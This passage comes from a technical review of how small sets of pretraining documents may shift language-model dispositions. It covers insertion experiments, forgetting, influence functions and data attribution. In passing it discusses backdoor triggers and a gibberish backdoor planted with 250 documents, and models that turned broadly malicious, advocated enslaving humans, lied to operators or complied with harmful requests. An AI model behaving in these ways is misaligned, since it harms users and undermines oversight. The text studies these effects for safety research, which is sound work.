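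The balance arose because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage. Early documents changed the weights more than later ones, but more training followed to overwrite those changes. The two effects happened to cancel, but they might not under a different schedule. The model had also forgotten part of each document before the next checkpoint, so the true losses were greater than these figures show.

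Other studies found similar forgetting in different settings. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions with their answers into training data. In one test, they trained a checkpoint of OLMo-7B, an earlier AI2 model, on questions repeated four times, which raised accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. They then continued ordinary pretraining for 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

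In a model of 124 million parameters, even questions repeated 144 times eventually lost their advantage. When Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated this experiment in a larger model, such questions still had a small but detectable advantage after a similar amount of further training, so heavy repetition may have a permanent effect.

Weight decay is one of two causes of forgetting that researchers have identified. It is a common training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the contribution of early updates gradually disappears. Bordt and colleagues show that models forget faster in practice than weight decay alone would cause. From the published training settings, they estimate that Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, had forgotten the text from the start of its training by the end.

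The other cause is interference, in which later updates push the same weights in different directions. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of models that retrieve web pages, used no weight decay, and its models still forgot. They retained an item best when it appeared late in training, but before the learning rate fell too low for them to learn it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the forgetting of repeated sequences to conflict with other training updates.

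All of these experiments measured how well a model remembers answers or text. A disposition might fade more slowly if later text on the same subject supports it, or faster if later text contradicts it. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that timing matters for dispositions too, but nobody has measured at successive checkpoints how a few hundred documents scattered over pretraining affect a disposition.

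### Whether other text dilutes the effect

The company-preference experiment could not separate the effect of the number of inserted tokens from the effect of their share of the corpus, but memory experiments have.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They added the same 80 million tokens of book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to both corpora, and chose at random how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. When a text appeared equally often in both corpora, models trained on the larger one remembered it less well, so the amount of other text does affect memory.

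Bordt and colleagues found the same dilution with benchmark questions. In their 124-million-parameter model, repeating the questions twelve times raised accuracy by 18 points when the model trained on about 5 billion tokens. With about 37 billion tokens, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. But the effect grew with model size. On the same 7 billion tokens, four repetitions raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 points in one with 1.6 billion parameters.

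When model size and the amount of training text increased together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, their effects partly offset each other. Four repetitions raised accuracy by 5.9 points in the smallest model, 11.0 in the next, and 15.6 in each of the two largest, although the largest had trained on thirteen times as much text as the smallest.

Model size may have hidden the same dilution in the company-preference experiment. If so, 300 documents would have less effect in a model trained on more than the 40 tokens per parameter that Graf and colleagues used. But remembering an answer and preferring a company are different effects, so the memory results don't settle the question.

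### Ten experiments in one run

Each run gives only one value per disposition, so studying several dispositions in the same run can save computing. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this idea with ten unrelated experiments. Their insertions included fictional facts, synthetic mathematics problems, benchmark answers and backdoor triggers. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training text, and the main run took 15 days on eight H100 processors.

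The run reproduced results from five earlier studies that had each trained separate models. Overall performance barely changed. The model scored 55.15% on benchmark questions that were not part of any experiment, and an otherwise identical model trained without the experiments scored 55.51%.

Combining experiments is valid only if they are independent, which Bordt and Pawelczyk define precisely. The distribution of each experiment's outcome has to be the same whether it runs alone or with any combination of the others. Testing every combination in full would defeat the purpose, so they developed a cheap check:

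1. Take a saved checkpoint and train it for 100 steps, with the data from one experiment replacing about 1% of the text.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data the model did not see.
3. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat this for each of the other experiments, then once with all of them together.

The results form a table with a row for each set of inserted data and a column for each outcome. A large value where the row and column belong to different experiments shows interference. To confirm that this check can detect interference, the researchers applied it to common benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The researchers found no significant interference among nine of their ten experiments. They could not check the tenth, which required certain texts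 to be absent throughout training, because the checkpoint had already been trained on them.

Experiments on several dispositions would be harder to combine than these. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours. Documents about AI systems that lie to their operators might also affect how often the model chooses sabotage, just as inserted arXiv papers made other arXiv papers more predictable.

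Even weak interference can add up. Suppose a run contains ten sets of documents, and each set raises its own disposition by 1 point and each of the other nine by 0.3 points. Every disposition would then rise by 3.7 points, and a researcher who assumed independence would overstate each set's own effect almost fourfold. The check would probably miss interference this weak, because scores fluctuate during ordinary training, by about 1 point on the mathematics problems, for example.

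Varying the combinations would avoid this bias. In each of 126 runs, the experimenters could flip a coin to decide whether to include each of the ten sets, so that every set appears in about 63 runs. For any one set, the other nine would be about equally common in the runs with it and the runs without it, so their effects would largely cancel. If the sets' effects are additive, the experimenters could use the same 126 runs to test all ten sets instead of one set, though ten tests require a stricter threshold. They would still need as many runs, because each run gives only one value for each disposition.

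Narrow preferences allow more randomisation within a single run. Zhang and colleagues randomised 50 product comparisons, so one run contains 50 coin flips, much as it would with pairs of documents. The average over those comparisons measures whether the model learned the individual preferences, but a general change that affected both products in a comparison would cancel, as with the arXiv papers.

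### Resuming from a checkpoint

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so many insertion experiments start from a partly trained model. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), an early example, inserted passages about fictional entities as training continued from intermediate checkpoints. It then measured how much the model's probability for the facts rose and how much of that gain was lost in later steps.

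To measure a disposition shift, experimenters could make two copies of a checkpoint and continue training one with the suspect documents and the other with placebos. If each copy trained on only the last tenth of the corpus, the 126 runs of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 250,000 H100 hours instead of 2.5 million. The copies would also share most of their training history, which should make their scores more similar and a small shift easier to detect. But the result would apply only to that checkpoint. Testing whether it holds more generally would require checkpoints from several pretraining seeds.

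The size of the effect can depend considerably on when it is measured. In a 100-step run, Bordt and Pawelczyk varied the share of text they replaced. Replacing 0.001% generally had no measurable effect, but that is only about 2,100 tokens, or roughly three documents like the developer's. Replacing 0.1%, or 210,000 tokens, with mathematics problems raised accuracy on the easiest such problems by 20 points. The developer's 300 documents contain almost the same number of tokens, but the conditions in this run were far more favourable because the model saw the problems within 100 steps and was tested immediately afterwards on problems of the same type.

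To estimate what remains in a finished model, the experimenters would have to continue to the end of pretraining, including the final fall in the learning rate, because the effect can shrink before then. In the study by Banaei and colleagues, the final effect of the early documents was about a fifth of the one measured soon after insertion. Even a completed run would probably overstate the documents' effect, because they would have arrived later than in the original run.

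The developer's documents are scattered throughout pretraining, so removing all of them would mean restarting almost from the beginning. Inserting them a second time, at a late checkpoint, would take less compute. In Banaei and colleagues' data, Wikipedia pages that the model had already seen gained 0.016 nats from another exposure, compared with 0.018 for new pages, so a second exposure can still have a measurable effect. That result also concerns memory rather than disposition, and a model whose disposition the documents had already shifted might respond less to seeing them again.

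To learn about the finished assistant, experimenters also have to repeat post-training for every copy, which takes more compute. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, propose a shortcut they call grafting. They train the base model on the new documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the weights of the existing assistant without repeating post-training.

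Training the assistant directly on the documents, instead of grafting, had side effects. Nutter and colleagues used documents that describe hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion. After direct training, a 14-billion-parameter assistant gave the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company from *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% in the original assistant. A researcher who trained the assistant directly could mistake this kind of damage for a disposition shift caused by the documents' content.

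Grafting may, however, give the wrong size for a shift. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the planted behaviours scored 42.5 out of 100 with grafting and 74.6 with direct training, compared with 27.2 in the original assistant. Nutter and colleagues also used large sets of documents, not a few hundred. Grafting assumes that post-training would have changed the weights in the same way with or without the documents. That assumption is risky for dispositions, because post-training reversed the direction of a shift in one model that Tice and colleagues trained.

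## Estimating a document's influence without retraining

Insertion experiments on dispositions are expensive because each training run gives only one value. Training-data attribution is meant to avoid the extra runs by scoring the training documents using one finished model. For a developer with 300 suspect documents and a model that is too expensive to retrain, attribution is an obvious method to try.

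The best-known methods use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would differ if one document had been missing from its training data. Influence functions come from a branch of statistics that studies how much a single observation can change an estimate. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

### The influence formula

The behaviour score, f, is a number that depends smoothly on the model's weights. Most studies use the model's loss on a short text, which they call the query. A count of harmful choices is unsuitable because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change any of the choices. The developer could instead use the average gap in log-probability between the harmful and the harmless action across a set of test scenarios.

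A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. The query gradient, q, gives the rate at which f rises as each weight increases. The document gradient, g, gives the same rate for the model's loss on the training document.

The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average training loss. It is a square table with a row and a column for every weight, and each entry records how fast the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves.

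For a model trained on n documents, the formula is

f(without the document) − f(with the document) ≈ (1/n) × qᵀ H⁻¹ g

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, and qᵀ means that the last step multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a full derivation. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Training minimises the average loss, so at the end its slope is zero for every weight. The pushes from the individual documents cancel out.
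2. Removing one document takes away its push, and the remaining pushes no longer cancel. The imbalance has size g/n.
3. The weights move until the slopes are zero again. They move a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves steeply. The inverse Hessian makes this conversion, so the movement is H⁻¹g/n.
4. Multiplying the movement by the query gradient gives the change in the behaviour score.

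The sign often causes confusion. If f is the loss on a query, a positive result means that removing the document would raise the loss, so the document helped the model predict the query. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows Koh and Liang's older convention, which describes giving a document more weight instead of removing it. Its formula has a minus sign, and a positive result marks a document that made the prediction worse. If f is a disposition score, such as a preference for harmful actions, a document that raised the score gets a negative result in the formula above, because removing it would lower the score. The disposition shift Δ has the opposite sign because it is the score with the documents minus the score without them.

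### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model consists of a single number, θ, and training sets it to the average of 1,000,000 document scores. The average is 0.10, and each of the developer's 300 documents scores 1. The behaviour score is θ.

Training arrives at the average if the loss for a document with score x is (θ − x)²/2. The document gradient is then θ − x, which is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 for a suspect document. The Hessian is 1, because the slope θ − x rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The query gradient is also 1. The formula gives

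(1/1,000,000) × 1 × 1 × (−0.90) = −0.0000009

for each document, and −0.00027 for all 300.

This case is simple enough to check exactly. The scores add up to 100,000. Without the 300 documents, they add up to 99,700 across 999,700 documents, an average of 0.09972992. The exact change is −0.00027008, so the estimate is off by 0.03%.

The method is appealing for effects this small because it needs only one model and no repeat runs. If θ were a rate, the shift would be 0.027 percentage points. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment would need about 86,000 runs per arm to detect that shift.

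Even here, the estimate gets worse as the group gets larger. Suppose every document scores either 0 or 1, so that 100,000 of them score 1. Removing all 100,000 lowers the average by 0.10, to zero, but the formula predicts a fall of 0.09 because it follows the slope at the starting point, and the true effect is slightly curved.

### What goes wrong in real networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where all the slopes are zero and the pushes from the documents therefore cancel. Developers usually stop training a language model long before that, so the pushes don't cancel even with every document included.

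The Hessian may also have no usable inverse. In the one-parameter model, inverting it means dividing by 1. If the loss were flat, it would mean dividing by zero, and if the loss curved downwards, the estimate would have the wrong sign. The loss of a large network is flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that the usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small positive constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

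Damping makes the calculation possible but changes the answer. With a damping of 0.1, the one-parameter model would have a curvature of 1.1, and the estimated effect of the 300 documents would fall from 0.00027 to 0.000245. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which such fixes moved the estimate away from the actual effect of removing a document.

The formula also uses only the final weights, so it can't account for whether the model read a document in the first week of training or the last. Other methods follow the whole training run. Unrolled differentiation, for example, tracks how a small change in one document's weighting would affect every later update. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that it tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the two methods approach each other when training lasts long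 enough, which may explain why influence functions work in networks that break the original assumptions.

The most serious problem for the developer is that the effects of individual documents don't add up to the effect of the group. If 300 documents teach the same thing and 100 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes nothing. Each of the 300 estimates is then close to zero, and so is their sum, even though removing all 300 documents would remove the behaviour. This probably applies to the gibberish backdoor, which 250 documents produced and 100 did not.

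A saturating dose curve causes a milder version of the same error. The last document added to a large set has less effect than the first, and estimates for single removals measure only the effect of the last. On the curve shift = M × T / (T + h), these estimates add up to a fraction h / (T + h) of the group's true effect. For the developer's 220,000 tokens, the sum would be 48% of the true effect if h were 200,000 tokens, which fits the company preferences, but 99% if h were 15 million, which fits the ship-dispatch results.

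### Three approximations

The exact formula uses a Hessian that is far too large to compute. The smaller of the two GPT-2 designs that Sindlinger and colleagues used has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries and take up about 62 petabytes. Even the document gradients are too large to store for a whole corpus, since each has one entry per weight.

Sindlinger and colleagues therefore compressed each gradient. They multiplied the gradient of each weight matrix by random matrices of +1s and −1s, which reduced it to 64 × 64 numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. They also scaled every gradient to the same length. The resulting score is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. It can rank documents, but it is no longer in the units of the behaviour score, so a developer can't add up 300 such scores and read the total as percentage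 points.

They compared three methods, which differ in how they treat curvature:

- *Gradient similarity* ignores curvature and replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which changes nothing when it multiplies a gradient. A document scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the query gradient. The only costs are one gradient per document and a quick comparison.
- *TrackStar* estimates curvature from the compressed gradients themselves. It records which directions are common across training documents and queries, and gives those directions less weight. Fitting this estimate takes one extra pass over the training gradients.
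- *K-FAC* approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It assumes that the two are statistically independent. Fitting takes a pass over the training data without compression, so this method costs the most of the three.

K-FAC saves a lot of space. A GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC's two smaller matrices have about 10 million between them. An extension called EK-FAC uses another pass over the data to correct part of the error from the independence assumption. In a smaller comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues found that this correction barely changed the ranking.

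In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy relates to the computing resources used. They trained GPT-2 models on random halves of a Wikipedia dataset and checked how well the summed influence scores of the included documents predicted each model's outputs. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

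| Method | Agreement with retraining | Stored data | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 4 minutes |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 5 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

The gradient dot product is a version of gradient similarity that keeps the lengths of the gradients. EK-FAC is slow because it recomputes the document gradients for every set of queries instead of storing them. LoRIF stores each compressed gradient as a product of two thin matrices, so the gradients can be compressed less heavily and still fit in the same disk space. In its most compact form, LoRIF needed only 4 GiB, but agreement fell to 0.14.

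Calculating a document's gradient takes about as much compute as training on that document once, so scoring a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as a pretraining run. Li and colleagues' largest test covered a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and preparing the stored gradients took about 200 hours on two H200 processors.

The developer already knows which documents are suspect, so scoring them takes 300 gradients, plus some for comparison documents and a sample of the corpus for estimating curvature. Searching an entire corpus for unknown causes takes much more computation.

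### Is there a stable effect to estimate?

An estimate can't be more reliable than the effect it describes. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tested whether removing one training example has a consistent effect on small image classifiers trained on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs. The researchers trained ten models with each example and ten without it, took five late checkpoints from every run, and used a t-test to compare the effect on each test image with zero.

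In most cases, the effect of the removal was indistinguishable from run-to-run variation. When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) When only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Larger models gave noisier results. When only the data order varied, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.37 with a three-layer network and to 0.79 with a vision transformer.

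The attribution methods predicted this unstable target poorly. For the digits with varying starting weights, none of their average scores correlated with the average effect of retraining. Cosine gradient similarity gave very consistent scores between runs, with an average p-value of 0.003, although the average p-value for the true effects was 0.33. Getting the same score from several models is therefore not evidence that the score is right.

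Some pairs of training and test images had a stable relationship, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for those. But finding them took the repeated retraining that attribution is meant to avoid. These are old results from tiny models, and it isn't clear how they apply to language models. Each digit image was 1/150 of its training set, a far larger share than 300 documents in a pretraining corpus. But 300 documents that share a theme may have a more consistent effect than one image.

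Mlodozeniec and colleagues address this problem by asking how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs. The classical derivation assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training finds it every time. The change can be measured by the difference in average or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to match the other.

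In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Documents with a similar effect might leave a model's average rate of harmful choices unchanged but make an unusually harmful model more likely.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the change without retraining. They train several models on the full data, calculate how each one's weights would respond to removing the documents, and compare the original and predicted models as two groups. In a test on predicting properties of concrete, the predicted models' outputs were closer to those of retrained models than the original models' outputs were. The method still needs several full training runs, but the same runs can be reused for every group of documents.

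### A test with 2,550 training runs

Li and colleagues ran an unusually thorough check of single-document estimates. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia and chose 50 of them at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one GPT-2 model on all the passages and 50 more models, each with a different chosen passage left out, making 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and batches, apart from the missing passage.

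They then measured how each removal changed the loss on 487 other texts, and averaged both these changes and the attribution scores over the 50 seeds. For each text, they ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by estimated effect. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.397 for LoRIF, with a 95% interval from 0.385 to 0.408, and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores compressed gradients in full.

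The estimates are therefore informative, but a correlation of 0.4 means that one ranking accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from noise left in the measured effects after 50 seeds, in which case the method is better than the correlation suggests. But the test favoured the method in some ways. Each passage made up about 0.1% of the training text, the models were trained on it three times, and the test averaged over 50 seeds, which a developer with one finished model can't do.

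A second experiment is closer in size to the developer's case. From a set of 232,585 passages, Li and colleagues removed the 128 that LoRIF ranked as most helpful for predicting a particular text, then retrained the model. The perplexity of that text rose by 0.87. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked passages instead lowered it by 0.07. Both figures are averages over ten texts, with three seeds each.

So removing about 0.06% of the training data can measurably change a model's predictions if an attribution method chooses the passages for their influence on one text. But the developer's filter missed its 300 documents for reasons unrelated to their influence, and the developer wants to know about a disposition across thousands of situations, which is much broader than the predictability of a single text.

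### Looking for documents that researchers removed

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked documents are related to the behaviour. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They then trained one GPT-2 model on the full text and another on the text without those sentences. If only the full model got a test question right, they treated the removed sentences as the source of that ability. Finally, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences for that question were among those removed.

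Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction removes the effect of what the two versions share, such as the subject matter. The table gives the results for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last column shows BM25, a standard keyword search that scores documents by the words they share with the query.

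| Removed construction | Questions | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives, such as "himself" | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Negative polarity words, such as "anymore" | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| Word order in "which" questions | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% | About equal to K-FAC |

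Keyword search has an unfair advantage with reflexives because the researchers found the sentences to remove by searching for reflexive words. Any sentence that a search for "himself" returned was therefore certain to be in the removed set. A search for documents that affect a disposition can't rely on this shortcut, because the relevant documents may have no words in common.

Attribution did worse on facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The researchers removed sentences that mention both parts of a fact, and many that mention only one. For a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts, compared with at most 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, and both beat keyword search. The sentences removed for facts made up about 1% of each corpus, so these results are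 still far better than chance.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the fact's two parts. But 22% had no verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these results to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

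The retraining used as ground truth was also noisy, because the researchers trained only one seed per model. On the public-domain text, the model trained without the removed sentences got 52 facts wrong that the full model got right, but it also got 30 right that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute these gains to interference between questions. For example, a model that was never trained on text about Warsaw won't mistakenly give Warsaw as the capital of another country. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, which could have changed some answers in both directions, so some of the 52 losses may have nothing to do with the missing sentences.

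Subtracting the incorrect version matters for dispositions. Without this step, the results were similar for facts and two of the constructions, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity words. A developer can apply the same idea by scoring each document by its influence on the harmful action minus its influence on the harmless one.

### Why a ranking is not a test

An attribution method always ranks some document first. If a million documents had random, normally distributed scores, the highest would typically be almost five standard deviations above the average by chance alone. The developer's documents would also get a positive or negative total score whether or not they had changed the model.

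A high score doesn't prove that a document affected the model, even when the document is clearly relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues compared questions the full model had learned to answer from the removed sentences with questions it had not. K-FAC generally found removed sentences more often for the learned questions, but for reflexives and "which" questions it retrieved sentences of the right type almost as often when they had not taught the model the answer.

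An influence score can't confirm that a document was in the training data, because the formula uses only the model's final weights and the document's text. It can also score a document the model has never read, in which case the score estimates what adding that document would do. If the developer had a second model trained without the 300 documents, the documents might score about as highly on that model.

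In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) separate several claims that are easy to confuse. Attribution scores can suggest which documents contributed to a behaviour. Reading those documents can suggest what they have in common, but not whether the model depends on that feature. To show that the data affects the behaviour, researchers have to change the data and compare the results. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a good rank correlation can hide scores with the wrong sign or effects close to zero, and propose at least three pretraining seeds for each version of the data.

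Highly ranked documents had little effect when Coalson and others used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 21%. Common function words and isolated odd tokens had raised the scores of harmless documents. When the researchers instead scored individual tokens, corrected for these distortions and suppressed the tokens responsible for toxicity during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The scores therefore contained useful information, but the researchers had to retrain the model to learn that the document ranking was a poor guide.

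### What a null comparison would require

A null comparison estimates how large a score would be if the suspect documents had no special effect. The developer would score other sets of 300 documents that lack the property under test, using the same method as for the suspect documents.

Random web pages would be a poor comparison, because the suspect documents would probably outscore them on topic alone. Test scenarios about AI systems have more in common with any story about an AI system than with a recipe. Placebo documents about honest AI systems, like those used in an insertion experiment, would be better. Here they should also come from the same corpus and similar points in training as the suspect documents, because a model may have smaller gradients on text it has already learned.

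With N placebo sets, of which b score at least as high as the suspect set, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

If the suspect set outscores all of 99 placebo sets, p is 0.01. With nine placebo sets, p can't be lower than 0.1. Ninety-nine separate sets of 300 would require 29,700 matching documents, which may not exist. An alternative is to mix the 300 suspect documents with 300 placebos, relabel them at random many times, and count how often the gap between the two groups is at least as large as the real one. This treats the documents as independent, so near-copies would make the result look more certain than it is.

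The developer should decide all of this before looking at any scores. It would also help to include prompts on unrelated subjects. If the suspect documents score just as highly for questions about cooking, the cause is probably something general, such as their length or an unusual format. Repeating the calculation in models trained with other seeds would show whether the result depends on one training run, but agreement between seeds isn't enough, as the image experiments showed.

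A suspect set that passed all these checks would differ from the placebos in its estimated influence, but only retraining can show whether estimated influence corresponds to a real disposition shift at this dose. Researchers could train small models with sets of 300 documents, where some sets shift a disposition by a known amount and others don't, and compare the predicted shifts with the measured ones. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their 2,550-run test, but only for single passages and the loss on individual texts. Until someone has done this for dispositions, the developer can use attribution to choose documents for an insertion experiment, but not to replace the experiment.

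## Tracing a trait to the documents behind it

Most attribution tests so far have traced one sentence, fact or grammatical construction at a time. A trait such as sycophancy or malice shows in thousands of different answers, so no single answer can represent it. Researchers therefore have to choose a number that measures the trait as a whole before they look for the documents behind it.

### Choosing a score for the trait

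The usual behaviour score is the probability of one answer, so it rises with anything that makes the answer's words more likely, including text unrelated to the trait. In *Concept Influence*, for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked about getting revenge, and a model fine-tuned on hostile opinions recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions then ranked training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food as the most influential. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) describes the same difficulty with unsafe answers in general, where a long answer draws on harmless training data as well as harmful data.

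Researchers can instead average over many answers. In *IF-GUIDE*, a study of toxicity, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first sampled answers from the model itself, but too few were toxic, and those few were too alike. They switched to toxic passages from a public benchmark and averaged the gradients. Averaging wasn't enough, because the 10% of documents ranked highest by the resulting score accounted for little of the toxicity. The later version worked partly because they subtracted the average gradient for harmless passages.

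Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, build a similar subtraction into the score. The model answers each test question ten times, and a second language model grades every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). With the sign chosen so that it points towards misalignment, the query gradient is

q = average of (s̄ − s) × (gradient of the answer's log-probability)

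where s is the answer's grade and s̄ is the average grade for that question. If two answers to a question get grades of 1 and 9, their weights are +4 and −4. Whatever they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, mostly cancels. The score also doesn't depend much on the particular questions, since using only half of them gave similar results.

### A direction instead of an answer

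Kowal and colleagues replace the answer's probability with a measure based on the model's activations, the few thousand numbers that represent each token at each layer. Researchers can average the activations for texts that show a trait, then subtract the average for texts that don't, to get a direction, v. Multiplying v by a text's activations, a, entry by entry and adding up the products gives v · a, which measures how strongly the text expresses the trait inside the model.

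Concept Influence uses v · a on a test prompt as the behaviour score in the influence formula and leaves the Hessian and the document gradient unchanged. The result estimates how much a document strengthened the trait's direction rather than how much it raised the probability of certain words.

Kowal and colleagues also show that two cheaper methods are simplified versions of this calculation:

1. Leave out the Hessian, as gradient similarity does.
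2. Ignore how the weights link the activations of the test prompt to those of the training example. What remains is how strongly the example pulls the activations along v.
3. Estimate that pull by comparing the example's answer with the answer the model would have written itself. This is the *projection difference*, v · (a for the example's answer − a for the model's own answer).
4. Drop the model's own answer as well. This is the *vector filter*, v · a for the example's answer.

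Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. On the same hardware, a billion examples would take about 37 years with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian, and almost two years with the vector filter.

The shortcuts lose information. The vector filter measures what a text expresses rather than what a model would learn from it, so a flattering answer scores highly even if the model already flatters people as much. The projection difference corrects for this. It was the best method for sycophancy on two of four datasets, and Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning.

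### Filtering by score and retraining

The main tests of these methods use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain makes a model misbehave broadly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) recounts the first known case, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to advocate enslaving humans.

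Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets covering opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless and half were bad. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a language model grade the answers for malice and sycophancy.

Removing the highest-scoring examples generally weakened the trait. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them. With the code dataset, the model trained on the full set had a malice score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high.

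Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as medical advice and opinions did. On the mathematics dataset, it sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. Training on wrong sums can make a model more malicious even though the sums themselves express no malice, which leaves the filter little to detect.

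The researchers also tried a real collection of assistant conversations, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave a malice score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. The 1.8-point rise in malice from the full collection is much closer to the shifts that a few hundred documents might cause. However, malice also rose with the amount of training data, so some of the reduction after filtering may come from training on less data.

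Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) also traces a behaviour that nobody planted. During preference optimisation, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire, an interpretability company, computed a direction from the difference between the model's answers before and after this stage. It then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the better and worse answers matched that direction. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful compliance by 63%, more than removing the pairs chosen by a gradient method or a language-model judge. The highest-ranked pairs demonstrated the behaviour directly, with the "better" answer complying with an objectionable request and the "worse" one refusing.

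### Which bad advice does the most harm

When half of a dataset is harmless, a method can succeed just by telling harmless examples from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues used datasets in which all 5,900 examples were bad advice, so their scores had to distinguish between more and less influential bad examples.

After training on wrong career advice, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave misaligned answers to 45% of broad test questions. The researchers then tried different ways of removing 20% of the training examples (1,180). For each way, they retrained the model 12 times, using every combination of four sets of starting weights and three data orders.

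| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by rating | No significant change |
| Least harmful, by rating | About 47% |

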